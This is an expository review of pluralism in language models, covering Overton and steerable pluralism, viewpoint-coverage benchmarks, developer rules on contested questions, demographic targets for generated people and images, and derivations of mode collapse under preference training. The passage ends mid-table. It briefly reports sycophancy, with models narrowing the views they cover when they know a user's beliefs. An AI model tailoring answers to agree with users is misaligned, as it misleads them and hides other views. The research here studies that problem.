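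Steerable pluralism starts from a list A of perspectives, such as cultures, schools of thought or particular values. A response faithfully reflects a perspective *a* if it is consistent with *a* or follows from it. A model is steerable with respect to A if its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects *a* for every question x and every *a* in A.

On the inequality question, an Overton reply would set out the minimum wage, education, a universal basic income and lower taxes, with the reasons people give for each. Every respondent in the imaginary survey would find their own answer in it. A steerable model would answer from a perspective the user names. It might recommend a basic income if asked for the view of someone who values security over growth, or education if asked for the view of someone who thinks low skills are the main cause of low pay.

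Steering works best when the perspective implies an answer. If a user asks for the view of a typical nurse, the model still has to choose among views, because nurses disagree about inequality too. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that such a request may need its own Overton window. They also warn that broadly defined perspectives can turn into stereotypes. Models also don't always keep to a perspective. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a chatbot drifts noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns of conversation.

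### From many replies to one

Preference training may already push models toward Overton replies. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which has had no preference training, with the chat version Meta made from it. They asked each model 434 short questions on controversial topics, collected five replies to each question, and had GPT-4 label each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

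Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model mostly gave both. The chat model's five replies to the same question were also much more alike, with an average vocabulary overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model, on a scale where 1 means identical words.

The researchers then checked whether the chat model had lost anything useful. For 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums, GPT-4 rated how fully a chat reply covered the content of each base reply and how helpful the base reply was. Base replies with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. The chat replies were also almost four times as long as the base replies, so they had room for points that the base model spread over several replies.

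These results complicate the evidence of mode collapse. If a model gives the same overview of four policies every time, a count of its replies shows no variety, although every user sees all four. But this defense applies only to long replies, not to one-letter survey answers or a model that always picks 42.

The study is also small. It used two sets of English questions, no model above 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. The temperature was 0.5, which suppresses a base model's rarer answers, so the comparison may have missed some useful views. As Lake and colleagues note, their method can't detect views that the base model lacks. A "both" answer is also not always good. For example, one question asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and giving two sides to that is false balance.

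### How many viewpoints a reply covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test than yes-or-no questions, which have only two sides to cover. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, they recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well replies from eight language models represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

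The researchers used the votes to sort the people who answered each question into groups with similar views. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, where 4 means "mostly represented". The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one held by about 61% of participants and the other by about 5%, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none.

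| Averages over 60 questions | Unweighted | Weighted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' replies pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Imaginary reply that covers one viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest) |

On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest group. The models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded, but the result suggests that a chatbot's usual balanced answer can leave most people feeling unrepresented, including those in the majority.

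Some of the shortfall may come from how coverage was measured. About 60 people answered each question, and the method split them into as many as 19 groups, so a viewpoint's coverage can depend on one or two ratings. On universal basic income, three models covered only one of the six viewpoints, and only one participant (1.7%) held it. The threshold is also hard to meet for a reply that presents several views. People who see their view get a sixth of the space, next to five views they reject, may reasonably say that the reply represents them only in part, so a reply could include every view and still score poorly.

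Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with results from an earlier study of political slant. Models whose replies seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. Bland centrist answers could produce this pattern, because they avoid offending people but represent few people's views. But the comparison includes only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

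Developers can directly train models to cover a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a method that trains a model to list perspectives and then summarize them for the user. The main reward is the share of views on a reference list that the model's perspectives match. Each perspective can match only one reference view, so a vague one can't count several times. The method also rewards the model for listing perspectives that differ from one another and for keeping to the format.

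The method made a large difference to Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. On an automatic test of whether replies expressed the reference views, it averaged 16.6 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when the prompt asked for several views, and 46.7 after training. The trained model also beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters, by 37% in relative accuracy.

The reference views are the weak point. A language model wrote them and people reviewed them afterward, so a high score partly shows that one model can predict what another would list. The researchers also had a language model add views until every situation had at least five. Where people hold only two positions, the scoring rewards the tested model for listing three more.

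### What developers tell their models to do

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, includes both kinds of pluralism. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The first sets the default, and the second lets a user ask for a particular side. Both are user-level rules, so a user's instructions can override them. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wants thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

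OpenAI last announced a revision on August 18, 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention changes on relationships with teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, along with "a few other small changes". They don't mention any change to the rules on contested questions.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, though according to the document, Claude may not always live up to it. In a 2026 post on elections, Anthropic cites the constitution's principle of treating different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" and says replies should help people reach their own conclusions.

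Fortune (2025) reported more specific instructions in Claude's system prompt, the text that Anthropic places before every conversation. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would take the description for their own. The first instruction rules out the modal target for political questions, and the second is a test of steerable pluralism. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Treating two political sides alike is an easier standard than covering all six viewpoints on gun control.

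Neither company says how often an opinion should appear across many replies. But a model that covers every view still has to decide how much space each one gets. In a 400-word reply to the inequality question, population matching would give the four policies 220, 80, 60 and 40 words, while equal shares would give each 100. Anthropic's "equal depth" is close to equal shares. The dispute over targets therefore recurs within a single Overton reply, but less is at stake because every reader sees even the 40-word policy.

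### Letting the user set the shares in pictures

Image generators can offer a similar choice. *Who Defines Fairness?*, from April 2026, describes a system that asks for a demographic target before it generates images of people. The system works with any generator that accepts written prompts.

1. The user enters a prompt, such as "a doctor", and a goal. The goal can be equal shares, the real shares in a country or the world, or percentages of the user's own.
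2. If the goal depends on statistics, GPT-4o supplies the groups and their shares, names its sources and gives a confidence score. One example for doctors has 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.
3. GPT-4o writes a version of the prompt for each group.
4. The system divides the requested number of images among these prompts in the target proportions.
5. It saves the target, the prompts and the sources, so that anybody can check them later.

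Some prompts, such as "a smiling person", have no relevant statistics. When GPT-4o finds none or returns low confidence, the system falls back on equal shares of six skin types, from very light to very dark. Users can replace this fallback with another distribution.

The researchers tested 30 occupations and six other prompts, mainly with a version of Stable Diffusion, and used software to measure skin tone. For high-status jobs, the second-lightest skin type made up 69% of the original images and the two darkest together less than 2%. With a target of equal shares, those shares became 27% and 30%. For low-status jobs, the darkest type fell from 34% to 18%. The fallback also worked well for prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", which had produced mostly darker faces. Every skin type ended up within 2 percentage points of its target.

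Three other generators, including DALL·E 2, also moved much closer to equal shares. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the published figures conflict. The original shares for high-status jobs imply an error of at least 0.22 by the paper's formula, but the paper reports 0.179.

Earlier methods sometimes overshot. EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to prompts, gave 77% to 93% of the people dark skin, depending on the status of the job. The researchers suggest that captions in training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so generators respond more strongly to words for dark skin.

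The tests provide little evidence about population matching, although the system offers it. The occupational targets were equal shares, a moderately uneven split, or a split dominated by one group, and the outputs shifted in the expected direction each time. But the researchers measured skin tone, which doesn't correspond closely enough to the racial categories in labor statistics to show whether a set of pictures matches the real racial makeup of doctors. They also didn't check whether naming a group changed clothing or backgrounds. They acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a group on purpose.

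### Where the choice comes back

When a user wants one picture of one CEO, the model can't show several people. The April 2026 system runs into this problem because it multiplies each group's share by the number of images and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the target is 33% women, the rule gives 33 women in 100 images, but for a single image it rounds 0.33 down to 0 and produces a man every time, as a modal target would. With six equal groups, every share of a single image rounds to zero, so the rule selects no group. The system could draw a group at random instead, but the result would then depend on the target again.

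A generator could show a grid of four different people and let the user pick, which is the closest image equivalent of an Overton reply. This suits someone choosing an illustration, but not an AI agent putting together a slide deck unsupervised. Even a grid of four has to leave out most groups.

Text has the same limit when a request calls for one answer. An overview of four positions would not help a user who asks for a one-line slogan on inequality, or who tells an agent to donate $50 to the best charity working on it.

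Many users also won't say which perspective or target they want. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of steering covers only M(x, a), where somebody has supplied *a*, so a developer has to choose a default for when nobody has. In a post on its survey of public views about model behavior, OpenAI says that probably no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, but it also stresses the power of a model's defaults. If nine users in ten kept the default, it would determine nine-tenths of the outputs, however many alternatives the settings offered.

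Population shares can also determine whether a view appears at all, because wide support is one way for an answer to count as reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found their viewpoints by asking about 60 Americans per question. A sample of that size has a 55% chance of missing a view that 1% of the public holds. Their unweighted score then gives each viewpoint they found the same weight, so it combines a rough population threshold with equal shares above it.

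Population shares still matter less here than under matching. Once a view is in the window, it no longer matters how many people hold it, and a developer could admit well-argued views that few people hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but add that language models are not yet good at this.

Letting users choose has a different drawback. If everyone in the inequality survey asked for the answer they already preferred, the model's outputs across all users would split 55/20/15/10, exactly as under population matching, but no user would see any answer other than their own.

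Models can narrow their answers in this way without being asked. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' replies with the separate claims that people made in open discussions. Models covered less of the range of claims when they had information about the user's beliefs. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations will often have this information, so a model that passes an Overton test with anonymous prompts may do worse with regular users.

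Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several personas with different perspectives side by side, so that users see other views without having to ask for them. They present it as a design to be tested and call for studies with real users. The designer would still have to decide which personas appear and in what order.

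## Which population should set the target

Zheng and colleagues had six language models invent US chief executives. Between 77% and 100% of them were women, depending on the model. The researchers compared these shares with the shares of women among current chief executives and among residents, and with an even split. For the same job, Richter and colleagues instead use the share of Fortune 500 companies run by women, which is roughly 10%.

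Other published figures offer more populations to choose from. *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026* (Lake, 2026) counts 55 women leading the largest US companies by revenue. Fortune (2026) counts 34 at the 500 largest companies in the world. Data USA, a statistics website, groups chief executives with legislators, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts all employed women.

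| Population | Share of women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of the Global 500, 2026 | 6.8% | Fortune |
| Chief executives of the Fortune 500, 2026 | 11% | Lake |
| US chief executives and legislators, 2024 | 29.6% | Data USA |
| US chief executives, 2025 | 33.0% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Employed people in the US, 2024 | 47.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US residents, 2023 | 49.8% | Zheng and colleagues |

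The six models produced too many women by any of these figures, but for other outputs, whether there are too many depends on the population chosen. If a model made 33% of its chief executives women, that share would match the people who hold the job, fall 17 points below the share among residents, and be three times the share in the Fortune 500. Better data would make each figure more precise, but it wouldn't tell us which group the model's chief executives should resemble, or whether there should be a target at all.

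Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. They review 13 established definitions of fairness and find that none supplies a target. Equality of opportunity, for example, compares how often qualified people in each group get what they qualify for. This works for loan applicants, who already belong to a group and either would or wouldn't repay, but not for invented characters.

### Four decisions behind a target

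In Zheng and colleagues' framework, turning a population statistic into a target takes four decisions, and the evaluator has to defend each of them.

The evaluator first states what the outputs distribute and for what purpose. In the evaluator's own case, they distribute the chance of being shown in a role, with each main character counted once, for prompts about the present-day world. Someone simulating a company's staff or reconstructing a 1950s boardroom has a different purpose and may need a different target.

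The evaluator must next decide whose representation counts, by naming the relationship that makes someone a member of the population and explaining why it matters for the stated purpose. Living in the US is one such relationship, and working there as a chief executive is another. Zheng and colleagues list several more, including citizenship, belonging to the intended audience, speaking a certain language, and being exposed to the system, but do not say which should count. Language affects what models produce. In a preliminary test of one model, 68.4% of the characters were women with English prompts and 43.2% with matching Chinese prompts.

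The evaluator then divides weight among the members. Zheng and colleagues give every resident the same weight *w* unless someone defends a reason for treating residents differently. If n of a country's N residents belong to a group, its share is

target share = (w × n) / (w × N) = n / N

The formula has no term for the job, so the target is the same for chief executives, nurses and cleaners. Equal weights are not treated as a neutral fallback, so an evaluator who can't defend any rule for dividing the weight has no target.

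Finally, someone has to supply the categories and numbers. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a 2026 audit of generated faces, uses the world population as one of its references. The United Nations publishes worldwide figures for age and sex but not for race, so the researchers assigned most countries to a single racial group. They put India, the world's most populous country, under "Others" with Latin America.

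Even where official statistics are good, the target depends on whom they count and when. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million invented Korean personas with official figures for sex, age and province. The personas' total variation distance was 0.018 from the register of residents for April 2026, but 0.006 from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. Unlike the census, the register includes citizens who live abroad. The register's distribution also moved between January 2025 and April 2026, by more than twice the smallest distance that Song and Hong measured between it and the personas.

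All these distances are small, because the makeup of a whole country changes slowly. Occupations can change faster. According to the *Employed full time* tables in FRED, a US economic database, 198,000 of the 1,063,000 salaried chief executives working full time in 2000 were women, or 18.6%. The 33.0% for 2025 covers a broader group of workers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model that matched the job in 2000 would look badly out of date today. Lake reports that women's share of Fortune 500 chief executives rose from 7.4% in 2020 to 11% in 2026.

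### Residents or jobholders

Zheng and colleagues accept residents as the reference population for ordinary prompts and reject current jobholders. They read "a CEO in the United States" as naming a society and a role within it. On this reading, the society determines which public the outputs represent, and the role determines only what the character does. They admit that the prompt's wording doesn't require this reading and adopt it as a premise.

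Zheng and colleagues reject jobholders as the target population because the makeup of an occupation results from a long process. They adapt a diagram by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi that follows people from their potential at birth, through the abilities they develop and the ways others measure those abilities, to the decision about who gets the job. Unequal schooling can create a gap early on, and biased assessments or discrimination can widen it later. The 33.0% figure combines these influences with any differences that people might consider fair, and the number alone doesn't separate them. Anyone who wants to use it as a target therefore has to explain why the outcome of that process should determine who appears in a story. Zheng and colleagues allow workforce figures when the stated aim is to match the workforce, as in a labor-market simulation.

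Defenders of workforce statistics argue that someone who asks for a CEO has named a job, so the people who do that job are an obvious comparison. They also argue that matching the workforce is more truthful, and that showing a fact doesn't endorse its causes, a point Zheng and colleagues accept. Defenders can also reply that resident population figures have a political history too, shaped by borders, migration and decisions about whom to count. Richter and colleagues add that users tend to prefer realistic proportions.

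The residents' target also has odd consequences. It would make about half of all nurses men. Applied to age, which AP-Bench doesn't cover, it would make about a fifth of US chief executives children. Zheng and colleagues could answer that age is a relevant difference between residents, but this brings back the question of who could realistically hold the job. Under their own rules, a target based on eligible people would need a separate defense. The 47.1% share of women among employed people is one rough version of such a target.

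Zheng and colleagues say that treating some residents' identity as incompatible with a role requires justification. A target of 33% women doesn't treat women as incompatible with running a company, since a third of the characters would be women running companies. The premise therefore counts against leaving a group out, but the exact figure of 49.8% also depends on weighting residents equally.

Some prompts call for a population that depends on the role. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue against penalizing an image generator for leaving out women when the prompt asks for a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete. But that was a men's tournament, so the prompt is more like one for a German soldier in 1943 than one for a CEO. For a CEO, they suggest that people may want equal numbers of men and women. They call the choice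 of reference distribution a main challenge for their method.

Researchers often seem to choose whatever data is available. Richter and colleagues found that studies of occupations mostly used labor statistics, while studies of subjects without such statistics, such as facial expressions, typically used an even split between men and women.

The right population depends on the use. An editor illustrating an article about who runs the largest US companies has good reason to prefer 11% to 49.8%, but a novelist who needs a chief executive for one scene does not, and readers are unlikely to treat the character as a statistic. Defenders of workforce figures also have to say which chief executives they mean. The gap between the Global 500 and all US chief executives is 26 points, wider than the 17 points between all US chief executives and US residents.

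The choice of population affects which outputs look wrong. Zheng and colleagues compared the sex of characters in six US jobs with both the workforce and the resident population. On average, all six models were farther from the workforce, with Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.21 to 0.33, than from the residents, at 0.15 to 0.28. But using the workforce instead of the residents increased the distance for some jobs and decreased it for others. For example, a model that writes only female nurses and only female engineers is equally far from the residents for both jobs. Measured against the workforce, its nurses are much closer to the target and its engineers much farther from it.

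### What AP-Bench measured

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to see how much the target matters across many prompts. It covers 12 places, including Brazil, Nigeria and New Zealand, and six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner. Six models wrote short stories and character sketches, 30 times for each combination, which produced 51,840 outputs.

Half of the prompts did not mention demographic details, and the other half required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any values. The main results come only from the second half, because models rarely mentioned race, religion or orientation unless required to.

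Another language model extracted the labels, using only explicit statements in the text, not names or occupations. One of the researchers checked it by labeling 432 outputs independently. On average, about 90% of the extracted labels were correct, and the model found about 94% of the labels it should have.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergences, so lower scores mean a closer match. The first three score columns use residents as the target, and the averages weight the three attributes equally.

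| Model | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sexual orientation | Average, residents | Average, equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 |
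| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 |

The averages measured against the residents range from 0.508 to 0.606. Small samples can't explain scores this high, because a model that matched the residents exactly would have scored about 0.03.

Changing the target from the resident population to equal shares for each category lowers each average score by only 0.04 to 0.07, because increases and decreases in individual scores partly cancel out. Zheng and colleagues found that the score for a single combination of place, role, format and attribute changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355 in either direction, depending on the model. When they applied pass marks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, between 13% and 40% of the combinations, weighted as in the averages, passed under one target and failed under the other.

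Much of the distance from the residents comes from sexual orientation. Heterosexual people make up 94% to 98% of the population in the six places with usable data, so Claude's score of 0.933 is possible only if almost none of its characters were heterosexual. The prompt may have caused this by requiring the model to mention orientation. Writers often mention a character's orientation because it is unusual, and the model may have followed the same pattern. The race scores are weak evidence for a different reason, because they come from only 28 of the 228 combinations used.

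These results therefore don't show what models do when a user just asks for a teacher. In a separate experiment with nurses, engineers and chief executives in four places, 79% of Gemini's characters were women when the prompt didn't mention demographics. The share was 48% when the prompt required only gender and 67% when it required all four attributes. For prompts without demographic requirements, AP-Bench has usable scores only for gender, which range from 0.116 to 0.291 when compared with the residents.

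### From a score to a verdict

Zheng and colleagues say a high score shows that a model is unfair only given two premises: that unfairness consists of distance from the right target, and that the measured score is close to that distance. Someone who cares mainly about whether every group appears at all could reject the first premise and rank the models differently.

The second premise relies on three approximations. A finite sample of outputs approximates the model's true distribution, statistics on residents represent the public, and the few targets the researchers examined represent all defensible targets. Sampling more outputs improves only the first approximation.

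It is still possible to limit how much an unsettled target can matter. If d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, then for any output distribution q and any two targets P and R,

|d(q, P) − d(q, R)| ≤ d(P, R)

Changing the target can't change the score by more than the distance between the two targets. For the sex of US chief executives, the shares among residents are only 0.002 from equal shares, but they are 0.15 from the shares among all chief executives and 0.37 from those among Fortune 500 chief executives. If several targets are defensible, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores instead of a single number. They use the residents' shares as a baseline for measurement and don't claim that matching them would be best for society.

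### Whose opinions count

The 55/20/15/10 split on inequality came from an imaginary survey, and the target would depend on who had answered it. Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who claims to represent human disagreement has to state "whose preferences define success". They reviewed research and found 18 cases of population matching with a clearly defined human reference. Ten compared models with countries or regions, five with subgroups, and three with an undivided population.

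For a political question, a country's residents are the natural choice, because they live with the resulting laws. But a developer may not know which country a user has in mind. A question in Spanish about how to reduce inequality could come from Mexico, Spain or the United States, and the best answer may differ among them.

Using the whole world avoids choosing a country but raises the question of weights. If the population consists of separate groups g with weights w(g), the share that gives answer y is

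P(y) = Σ w(g) × P(y | g)

Suppose a policy has 20% support in a country of 90 million people and 80% support in a country of 10 million. Counting people equally gives 26% support, while counting countries equally gives 50%. If 70% of a chatbot's users live in the smaller country, support among users is 62%, and the most common answer changes. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* also requires choosing the population first.

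Wu and Bodhwani point out that the formula works only for groups that don't overlap. Dividing people more finely also leaves fewer answers per group. A survey of 1,000 people split evenly into 40 combinations of age, sex and religion has 25 people in each, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Using the overall average avoids this problem but can hide errors within groups.

A company might prefer to match its own users, since they receive the answers. This would leave out people who can't afford the product or don't want it, although its answers may affect them too. If the company counted prompts instead of people, the heaviest users would have the most influence.

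Experts are a better reference for the factual parts of a question. Economists probably know more than the general public about how a higher minimum wage affects employment. But they have no special authority on how much unemployment a country should accept in return for higher pay, and a survey of economists would mix their knowledge with their values.

People who write on the internet are the default population for a model trained mostly on web text, and those who write more count for more. A researcher studying online culture has a good reason to match them. For other uses, the ease of collecting their text doesn't make their opinions a suitable standard.

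The objection to using jobholders applies to opinions as well. People's opinions depend partly on schooling, advertising and censorship, and a survey can't separate these influences from considered judgment. In a country where the government controls the press, matching public opinion would partly mean repeating the government's messages. Anyone who rejects the 33.0% figure because of how it came about needs a reason to defer more to the shares in an opinion survey. One possible answer is that people are entitled to their opinions however they formed them, but not to the results of discrimination in hiring.

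The date of the survey can matter even more for opinions than for demographics. Suppose support for a policy rises from 45% to 55% over five years. A model that matches the older survey understates support by 10 points, which few users would notice. A model that always gives the majority answer from that survey now gives the minority answer every time. A model that gives both answers equally often would stay at 50%, unless new positions had entered the debate.

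## Why training pushes models toward the majority answer

Even after a developer has chosen a population, ordinary training makes it harder for the model to match it. Text prediction pushes a model's answers toward the frequencies in its training text, but preference training then tends to concentrate them on whatever most raters liked.

### Predicting text

When a model learns to predict text, training reduces its loss, which at each point is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the inequality question appears many times in the text, followed by the four answers in the survey's 55/20/15/10 proportions. If the model gives answer i with probability q(i), its average loss is

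−Σ p(i) log₂ q(i)

A model that gives the four answers in their true shares has an average loss of 1.68 bits, and one that gives them equally often has a loss of 2.00 bits. A model that gives A 97% of the time and each of the others 1% has a loss of 3.01 bits, because its loss is very high whenever one of the others comes up. No distribution has a lower loss than the true shares, so this phase of training favors population matching, where the population is the people who wrote the text.

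Sorensen and colleagues make this argument about internet users and add two qualifications. A model that sees the same text more than once may memorize it, and the surrounding words often hint at the answer. For example, if the question appears on a trade union's website, a good predictor will give the minimum wage a probability of more than 55%.

### Preference training with two answers

Slocum and colleagues work out what preference training does when there are only two possible answers, y and y′. A share p of raters prefers y. The starting model gives the answers with probabilities π_ref, and the trained model with probabilities π.

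1. The developer fits a reward r to the raters' choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that p = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)). With enough comparisons, the fitted rewards reproduce the raters' split exactly. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for an 80/20 split and 0.20 for a 55/45 split.
2. The developer trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the trained model's own answers, and it is zero if the model hasn't changed. A larger β makes any change more costly.
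3. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to the other can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to have the same value for both answers. Rearranging gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".
4. By the first step, e^r(y) is proportional to p. Substituting it gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters means odds of 4 to 1, which training raises to 4^10, or about a million to one. The model then gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. A 55/45 split means odds of 1.22 to 1, which become 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the majority answer about 88% of the time.

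| Raters who prefer the answer | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, it matches its raters only at β = 1. Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point and also contains a bonus for varied answers. Lowering β lets the model learn more from its raters, but it also shrinks that bonus. DPO has the same optimum.

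The formula extends to more than two answers if one set of rewards can explain all the raters' choices. For the inequality question, if the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, a higher minimum wage, which 55% prefer, becomes 99.996% of the model's answers.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes the result of ideal training, in which the reward captures the raters' split exactly, the model can represent any distribution, and training continues to the optimum. Stopping early would leave the answers less concentrated.

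The result also depends on how often the starting model gave y. If it did so only 10% of the time, a 55% majority of raters preferring y would raise that to 45% at β = 0.1, so the minority's preferred answer would remain more common. An 80% majority would still raise y above 99.99%.

A more doubtful assumption is that raters judge the answer itself. They usually compare whole replies, and someone who favors a higher minimum wage might still choose a well-written case for a basic income. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that ratings of greetings and routine facts often carry no information about values, and that raters in a hurry may rely on surface features. If such ratings were random, p would be 50% and the formula would not change the starting odds. But if replies with some surface feature won 51% of comparisons, training at β = 0.01 would produce that feature 98%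 of the time.

Slocum and colleagues slightly overstate this point. They suggest that a model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters had no strong preference between them. Their own formula gives that result only if raters clearly prefer one synonym or β is very small.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer that appears once in a million runs meets that condition, but no user is likely to see it.

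### An objective that leads to collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the collapse comes from the objective rather than the training algorithm. They show that training on the penalized objective amounts to moving the model toward a fixed distribution, the π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) of the derivation. With a weak penalty, that distribution usually has nearly all its probability on one answer or a few similar ones, so a better algorithm would only make the model concentrate on those answers more reliably.

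The argument applies to any reward, including automatic checks of math and code, where β can be far smaller. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 22,000.

Equal rewards don't restore variety either, because training then keeps the ratio between the answers the same as in the starting model. If that model named Mexico 90 times as often as Paraguay when asked for a Spanish-speaking country, a reward for correctness wouldn't narrow the gap, however small β is, because both answers are correct.

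Two other papers find further pressure toward collapse when the ideal conditions don't hold. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study models trained to maximize average reward with no penalty. Each answer's update depends on its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two answers earn 1, a third earns 0, and the model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so the two good answers get updates of 0.10 and 0.06, and the more common one increases its lead even though both are equally good. The drift slows as the bad answer disappears, so the amount of collapse depends on how long training lasts. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm ended up mostly in one of them.

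*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training in which answers are simply right or wrong. The ideal model would keep all the right answers in their starting proportions. The paper makes a qualitative prediction that a model unable to represent this ideal distribution will, under a weak penalty, give up variety for even a small increase in its share of right answers.

### Raters prefer familiar text

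The two-answer derivation starts from disagreement among raters. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cause of collapse that would remain even if they all agreed on the quality of the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to process. If raters judge text this way, they will prefer the more typical of two equally good replies.

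The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and used two base models to estimate how probable each reply was. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. The weight of this effect, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

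To see what such a bias does, they write the reward as true quality plus α × ln π_ref(y). The optimum then becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality/β)

For equally good answers, only the first factor matters. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to about 0.15. If the starting model gave two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the trained model would give them about 94% and 6% of the time. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict any real model's behavior, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from average probabilities per token in long replies.

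Replies matched on correctness can also differ in quality. A more predictable reply may be clearer, and a very improbable one is often defective, so part of α may reflect a reasonable judgment of quality.

Replacing the human raters with AI judges probably wouldn't help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges also favor text they find easy to predict. In its own tests, training after the text-prediction phase made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as a judge.

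### Models before and after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues compared people's answers with those of models before and after "alignment", their term for the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test, and averaged the results over five prompts. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and people's, so a higher number means a worse match.

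| Human answers | Llama 2 13B, before → after | Gemma 7B, before → after | GPT-3, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Japan | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.43 |
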